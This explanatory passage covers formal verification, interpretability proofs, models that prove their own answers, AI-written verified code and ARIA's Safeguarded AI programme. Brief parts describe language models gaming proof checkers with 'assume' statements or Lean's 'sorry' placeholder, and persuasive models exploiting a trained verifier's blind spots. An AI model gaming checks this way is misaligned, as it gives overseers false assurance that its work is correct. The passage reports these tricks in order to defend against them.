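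A verifier can find such a reason by starting with every feature fixed and freeing them one at a time. If freeing a feature lets the output change, the verifier fixes that feature again; otherwise, it leaves the feature free. One pass is enough, because a feature that the verifier could not free earlier cannot be freed later, when more of the input can vary.

At (1, 1, 0) every order gives the same reason. At (1, 1, 1) the order matters:

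| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | free x₁ | free x₂ | keep x₃ | x₃ |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | free x₃ | keep x₂ | keep x₁ | x₁ and x₂ |

Both reasons are minimal, but only x₃ is the smallest. To find the smallest, a program can collect the groups of features that change the output when freed together. Here the groups are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each group, and x₃ is in both. Choosing the fewest features that include one from every group is an NP-complete problem called minimum hitting set, though modern solvers can often solve it in practice.

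With images, researchers usually let each free pixel change only by a limited amount, so the verifier has to prove local robustness with some pixels held fixed. Which pixels form a sufficient reason depends heavily on the limit. If the network is locally robust when every pixel can change by that amount, even the empty set is a sufficient reason.

### How hard are reasons to find?

For a linear model, finding the smallest reason is easy. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2.5 is positive, where each feature is 0 or 1. An applicant with (1, 1, 1) scores 3.5. Freeing x₃ can lower the score by 1 and freeing x₂ can lower it by 2, so the score stays positive if both are free. Freeing x₁ as well could lower it by 3 more, to −2.5, so x₁ is the smallest reason. The method is always to start by freeing the features that can lower the score least.

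A program can quickly check a proposed reason for a decision tree's answer by confirming that every leaf still reachable under that reason gives the same answer. But Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, even for trees.

For a neural network, checking whether a single set of features is sufficient is already a verification problem. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder for ReLU networks, because it requires a search over sets and, for each set, a search over the values of all the other features.

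| Model | Check one set | Find a minimal reason | Find the smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | one verification | one verification per feature | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete |

Approximation does not help in the worst case. With 10,000 features, finding a set guaranteed to be at most about 90 times as large as the smallest is in the same hard class of problems.

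Researchers have mostly computed proved reasons for trees, collections of trees, linear models and small neural networks. α,β-CROWN's quickest proofs about VGG-16, a larger network that classifies images, took 9 seconds each. Each input image has 50,176 pixels, so one proof per pixel would take more than five days even at that speed, and the proofs get harder as more pixels become free. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, that pixel has to stay fixed. The final set of fixed pixels is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

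Proved reasons can also include more features than a person would want, because they have to hold even for inputs that never occur. If a reason fixes "30 years in the same job" but leaves age free, the proof has to cover 20-year-old applicants with 30 years in the same job.

### Training networks to give reasons

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a candidate reason for each of its predictions. For each image, the network outputs a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pixels that score at least 0.5 form the candidate reason. The training program then alters the other pixels and runs the network again. It penalises wrong predictions, predictions that change after the alteration, and large reasons.

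The program can alter the other pixels in three ways, which correspond to different definitions of sufficiency. It can set them to a fixed value such as zero, choose them at random, or search for the most damaging change within a limit. The table gives the results for the last of these, where each pixel could change by up to 0.12:

| Images | Pixels in the reason | Reasons that survived the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
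|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

On ImageNet, the network produced a reason in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while three post-hoc methods took two to four and a half minutes on ordinary networks. Anchors, one of the three, gave reasons that held more often than the network's (88.94%), but they included a fifth of the image.

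The method also worked on text. On film reviews, the proposed reasons contained 29% of the text on average, and 98% of them preserved the prediction when a blank replaced everything else. When random words replaced the rest, the reasons had to include about half of the text. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point.

Training encourages sufficiency but does not prove it. The survival rates come from attacks, which can miss a damaging change, so the true rates may be lower. Even by this measure, almost a fifth of the ImageNet reasons were insufficient.

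Small reasons are also easy to misread. For a digit, 1.42% of the image is about 11 pixels, but that does not show that the network can recognise a digit from 11 pixels, because the others stay within 0.12 of their original values. In the version with random values, fixing about 5 pixels preserved the prediction 99% of the time, which is surprising if the rest of the image is noise. The network both chooses the pixels and classifies the altered image, so it may have learned to encode its answer in its choice of pixels, as some graph networks do with their highlights.

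Nor is the network self-explainable in the strict sense, because changing a pixel's score would not change the prediction.

A verifier could still use these proposals to reduce the number of proof attempts. One proof would establish that a set of 11 pixels is sufficient, and 11 more attempts would show whether it is minimal. Freeing the pixels of a digit one at a time takes 784 attempts.

### Proving that part of a network is enough

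Researchers can ask the same question about the inside of a network. A circuit is a set of components that is supposed to do a task without the rest of the network. OpenAI's circuits for matching quotation marks and brackets passed tests on examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs.

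They give the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is fixed, for example at zero. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the whole network, they remove one component at a time and keep it out if the proof still succeeds. The components are single neurons for handwritten digits, and filters (groups of neurons that look for one pattern across the image) for the other tasks. They compared this with the usual method, which checks only sampled inputs:

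| Images | Components, sampling | Sampled circuits that agree over the whole range | Components, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the range. The proved circuits needed only a few more components. This is strong evidence against trusting a circuit just because it works on some examples, at least for these small vision networks.

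Setting the removed components to zero is an arbitrary choice, since they might never all be zero in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also proved circuits correct when the removed components are set to any values they could take on some input in the range. On CIFAR-10 this took 90 minutes per circuit. Only 46% of the circuits found by setting components to zero met this standard.

Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit that is too large. In a simplified version of an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network has three components with the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Both copies can be removed together, but removing either one alone breaks the circuit, so one-at-a-time removal keeps both. Input features never cause this problem, because fixing more features cannot make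 a reason insufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that it also disappears for circuits if the proof lets the removed components take a wide enough range of values, in any combination. They also computed a lower bound on circuit size, again using minimum hitting sets, this time over groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the network. Some of their circuits matched this bound.

The proof shows that the circuit, a smaller network of 16 neurons, is enough to recognise a digit within the tested range, but someone still has to work out what the neurons do.

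### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross and colleagues started with transformers whose workings they could describe. Each has a single layer and 8,320 parameters and is trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Accuracy averaged 99.92% over 151 trained networks.

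The networks give more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. In the list (12, 39, 40, 5), 40 gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets 23% and the others almost none. The networks then copy each number to the output in proportion to its attention, so 40 gets the highest score.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention mixes the numbers in a list. If the network is right about every list ending in 5 that contains only 40, 5 and 12, and every list ending in 5 that contains only 40, 5 and 39, it must also be right about (12, 39, 40, 5). So the proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). There are 87,360 such combinations, each with a few possible arrangements. The bound is looser because one failure can mean that many other lists have to be counted as wrong, including some that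 the network gets right.

Some proofs are shorter still and do not go through these combinations. They rely on the observation that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and they assume the worst case for everything else.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
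| Use the rule that attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking shared quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of a trick that depends on understanding the network. Suppose a proof needs a lower bound on −y + (y + z), where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, but this requires y to be 10 and 0 at once. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z, which is y + 0.5, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5 and the second is z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the new bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is exact.

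The savings grow quickly with the length of the list. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ lists to run, but the work for the second proof in the table would grow only about sixfold.

The results also provide a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity. Among Gross and colleagues' networks, those whose attention followed the size rule more closely tended to have tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. Grading explanations this way requires a formal measure of success, such as whether the network picks the largest number.

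### The errors that no explanation covers

The size rule describes attention very well. By one measure, the pattern it captures is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But the network calculates attention by multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers), and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the guarantee became worthless. Each simplification leaves a small error, and without knowing how these errors interact, the researchers had to assume that they all reinforce one another.

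The same thing happens with simple sums. Ten thousand errors of size 0.01 could add up to 100, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is usually around 1. A proof cannot assume the signs are random, because training might have produced a hidden pattern. Multiplying out the matrices would give the real error but would also make the proof longer.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. If none exists, more research on a network would not help. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which could assume independence unless there was evidence against it. Such an estimate might be very useful, but it would not rule out the worst case.

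### From picking the largest number to arithmetic

Later work covers harder tasks. A well-studied transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. According to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), the proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. Turn each number into angles on a circle, using five different speeds of rotation.
2. Combine the angles of the two numbers, using standard formulas from trigonometry.
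3. For each possible answer c, add up five cosines that measure how well c matches the combined angles, and choose the c with the highest total.

For 100 + 20, the answer 7 differs from the sum by 113, which is a whole number of turns at every speed, so all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5. For the answer 8, the five cosines add up to about −2. Using several speeds makes it easy to tell neighbouring answers apart.

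The original analysis did not explain how the network's ReLU layer performs its part of the calculation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this with a formal proof, describing the layer as a form of numerical integration in which many neurons each add a thin slice to approximate a smooth curve. Wu and colleagues have also applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition and combining two rearrangements of a set of objects.

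These tasks have known answers and a neat mathematical structure. Complete explanations are rare even for networks of this size. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded Gross and colleagues' project. The largest one that the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters but failed. Verifiers can prove or disprove properties of the much larger ACAS Xu networks without anyone understanding how those networks work.

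### Could this work for large models?

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main goal from understanding networks fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

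The difficulty of the original goal was only one reason for Anthropic's decision. Lindsey also writes that models increasingly solve problems without putting their reasoning into words, and that recent misbehaviour by AI systems needs investigating now. So the announcement is better evidence that these problems are urgent than that the original goal is impossible. Still, a compact proof needs the kind of complete account of a model that the team found so hard to produce, whereas a monitor can be useful with only a partial one.

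Some researchers are much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of flaws in their design and in the tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image classifier were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data. Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but argues that it does not mean interpretability is about to be solved.

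If Cammarata is right, explaining large models will take much less work, especially if AI agents run most of the experiments. But a neuron that responds mainly to one thing may also respond weakly to others, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of those weak responses. Even in Gross and colleagues' one-layer networks, where the main pattern was hundreds of times stronger than the next, the shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees because of such small effects. In a large language model, these effects could build up over dozens of layers.

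Compact proofs are more likely to succeed first on networks designed to leave few unexplained errors, such as sparse ones, and on tasks with a precise measure of success. They would be most valuable for claims about all possible inputs, when there are too many inputs to test individually and a verifier would have to split the problem into too many parts.

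## Can an AI system prove that its outputs are correct?

It is hard to prove much about a large AI model, but checking one of its answers can be easy. If the model supplies a proof with the answer, a small program can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. The model can be huge, unreliable or even malicious, because the checker rejects any invalid proof, regardless of its source. Users have to trust only the checker, the specification and the assumptions. The guarantee covers only answers that come with a valid proof, and the model may fail to find one.

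### A program with its proof

This approach is most developed for software. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The following Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
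    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the assumption that the list is not empty. The two `ensures` lines give the specification that the result, m, is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The `invariant` lines are the core of the proof and state that m is in the list and that none of the first k numbers is larger than m. For the list [3, 8, 5], m starts at 3, becomes 8 and stays at 8.

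Dafny checks three things:

1. The invariants are true before the loop starts, when k is 1 and m is the first number.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps them true. If the next number is larger than m, it replaces m, and it is also larger than everything before it.
3. When the loop stops, k equals the length of the list, so the invariants imply the specification.

It also checks that the loop eventually stops and never reads past the end of the list. The induction is the same kind used to prove that a drone stays within its band, and here it covers lists of every length.

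Dafny passes these checks to an SMT solver, so users must trust the solver as well. The proof assistant Lean instead uses a small core program, called the kernel, to check every step of a written-out proof. Users have less code to trust, but the proofs usually take more work to write.

### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to answer a question and then convince a verifier that the answer is right. Here the verifier is ordinary code that someone has written for one type of question. It can put several rounds of questions to the model before it accepts or rejects the answer. Three properties matter:

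- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, the probability that the verifier accepts is at most a small number s, whatever model it is dealing with.
- **Completeness:** for every input, some ideal prover can always convince the verifier of the right answer.
- **Verifiability:** the trained model gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it for a certain share of inputs.

The first two properties are proved once, by analysing the verifier's code. Soundness holds even against a model with unlimited computing power and access to that code. Verifiability is an average over some distribution of inputs, and researchers estimate it by testing. A user therefore has a strong guarantee about any answer the verifier accepts, but no guarantee that the model can prove its answer to the next question.

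This notion of soundness allows a small chance of error because some verifiers use random questions. If each question exposes a wrong answer half the time, a wrong answer has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent questions. The model must not have access to the questions in advance.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where no questions are necessary and s is zero. The model outputs its answer and two more whole numbers as the proof. For 30 and 42, it could answer 6 and give 3 and −2. A verifier can then check that 6 divides both numbers and that:

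3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No proof exists for a wrong answer. If the model answered 3, it would have to give a combination of 30 and 42 that equals 3, but every such combination is a multiple of 6. If it answered 12, the verifier would find that 12 does not divide 30.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. The table shows the results on 1,000 new pairs:

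| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and some intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the greatest common divisor. The model also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than copy those steps. Training with rewards took four million rounds, compared with 100,000 for the best method.

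With the best method, the verifier rejects 4% of the answers. About two thirds of the rejected answers are correct, but the user cannot tell which. The 96% that the verifier accepts are certain to be correct, whereas an accuracy score of 99.8% does not guarantee that any single answer is correct.

The experiment demonstrates the principle on a task that ordinary code already does perfectly. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, but finding the proofs may take an impractical amount of computation. Each new skill also needs its own handwritten verifier and, with current methods, its own model.

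### Turning a network into a program

Another option is to replace the network with a program and prove that the program is correct. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the first step for small recurrent networks. They trained a network on a task, simplified its weights and looked for a pattern in its internal states. If the states formed tight clusters, the method labelled them with bits or whole numbers and searched for the simplest formulas that linked one state to the next.

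For adding binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The extracted Python program uses the method people learn at school. It adds the two digits in each column to the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that this algorithm correctly adds any two binary numbers. They wrote this proof by hand, and it is the only one they report.

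The networks had learned all 62 tasks with 100% accuracy, and the method produced a perfect program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples of inputs and outputs. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed.

The extraction failed for two main reasons. Sometimes the network's internal states were too noisy or distorted to label correctly, as when the task was to subtract the absolute values of two numbers. In other cases the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of in separate clusters, as when the task was to find the most frequent number so far. The method also failed to extract programs for recognising palindromes and balanced brackets. A program for image recognition would be much harder to extract, which fits Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that explicit code can replace machine learning.

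When extraction works, nobody has to trust it. The proof is about the program, and developers can deploy the program and discard the network.

Researchers can sometimes prove directly that a learned component answers correctly. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small blocks trained on three language models to answer questions by following chains of statements. Each of the 23 blocks that learned the task has a proof that it never wrongly answers "yes". The proofs also show that the blocks answer correctly at every size, provided the statements do not form a cycle and the question is about two different people. Lean has checked nine of the proofs.

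Five other blocks did not learn the task, and the checks rejected them all. One of these gave the right answer in all 3,000 random tests when it could run for as long as it needed, but it failed on chains of four or more statements when limited to the number of steps it would have in use. The proofs assume that the language model has passed the right bits to the block, and only testing can show how often it does.

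### How well can AI write verified code?

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The tasks were in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
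|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Proving the code correct was much harder for the models than writing it, which was easy. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for machine integers, which can overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worst in Lean because their Lean training data was mostly mathematics rather than programs.

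A model can also try to get past the checker without a proof. Dafny and Verus have a command for assuming a statement, and a program that assumes a falsehood can "prove" anything. Lean has a similar placeholder, `sorry`. Bursuc and colleagues searched for such tricks automatically and prevented the models from editing the specifications.

These results are from September 2025, and the leading models are now several generations newer, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do today. Progress was already fast on an older set of 782 Dafny programs that needed only proofs, where the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

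The tasks were also small, and their solutions were typically under 100 lines. Newer work is moving towards real software. VeriStruct, a 2026 system, verified nearly all the functions in 11 Verus data-structure modules, such as linked lists and hash maps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark and a second one, Dalek Bench, where an AI must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing project.

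### What verified software has withstood

Verified software has done well against skilled attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to protect vehicles such as a small quadcopter and an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. At the start of the project, professional hackers took control of the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote much of its software with formal methods and gave the hackers the source code and six weeks to try again, but the hackers could not break in.

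In the second, harder phase, the team installed seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, on one of the quadcopter's computers to separate the critical software from an unverified camera program. The hackers started with full administrator control of the camera program's side. They destroyed that program mid-flight but could not break out or affect how the quadcopter flew. Most of a system can therefore remain unverified if a verified part contains it. A similar arrangement could limit the damage from an untrusted AI.

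The tests excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access. Proofs also gave no protection where their assumptions were wrong. The researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in the verified compiler CompCert. These were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. He found no errors in the verified part after six years of processor time.

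The main problem was the amount of human work required. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and the team spent nine more improving the tools. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving a million-line program correct would take over 1,000 person-years. If AI can write most of the proof, people could do far less of this work without weakening the guarantee, because the same checker examines every step.

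### Why Safeguarded AI changed course

That prospect led ARIA, the British research agency, to redesign its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to build a gatekeeper like the one described in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, with specialised AI systems writing the world models and proofs.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the specialised AI work shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who led the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into open-source tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would also use the tools for training, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

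ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. In a new *Safeguarded AI* plan published in May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple, added that governments were now less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. She chose instead to make society more resilient to attacks. One candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

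The new goal is easier to achieve but more limited. A gatekeeper restricts what an AI can do only if the AI's developer agrees to use one. A verified firewall protects a power grid even from AI systems that nobody restricts, but only against attacks whose traffic goes through it.

### Proving the wrong thing

As AI takes over the proofs, more depends on the specification. Without the line `ensures m in a`, the specification in the Dafny program would also allow a program that returned 16 for the list 3, 8, 5. With only that line, it would allow a program that always returned the first number. Dafny would accept a proof in both cases. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

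Experts can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and prohibited repetition. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result.

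An automatic test exposed the mistake. The test takes examples with known answers and checks that the specification accepts the right answer and rejects altered ones. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the specification should accept 2, 3 and reject an empty list. The test is only as good as its examples and alterations, and someone still has to supply the right answers.

Sometimes the request itself is unclear. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, "remove duplicates" could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Lahiri points out that only the user can say which is right. TiCoder, a system he helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different outputs and asks the user which output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The questions were about short, self-contained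 functions, and finding the right questions for a large system would be much harder.

### Answers that no program can check

Some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian or giving advice, have no formal specification. Whether someone should change jobs, for example, depends on what they value and on facts about the future. A model might prove parts of its advice, such as that a budget adds up or that a schedule has no clashes, but not that the advice is good.

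*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores replacing the handwritten verifier with a trained one. But a trained verifier may have blind spots, and unless someone proves that it is sound, a persuasive model could learn to exploit them.

A person can also act as the verifier by questioning the model before accepting its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this case, allowing for human error. It distinguishes a limit on false acceptance that holds for every strategy a model might use from one that holds only on average over a set of tasks.

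Asking more questions helps only if the person's mistakes are independent. If a wrong answer has a 20% chance of surviving each of five independent questions, it has a 0.03% chance of surviving all five. But if the person has a misconception that the model's replies keep reinforcing, the fifth question may be no more likely to expose the error than the first.
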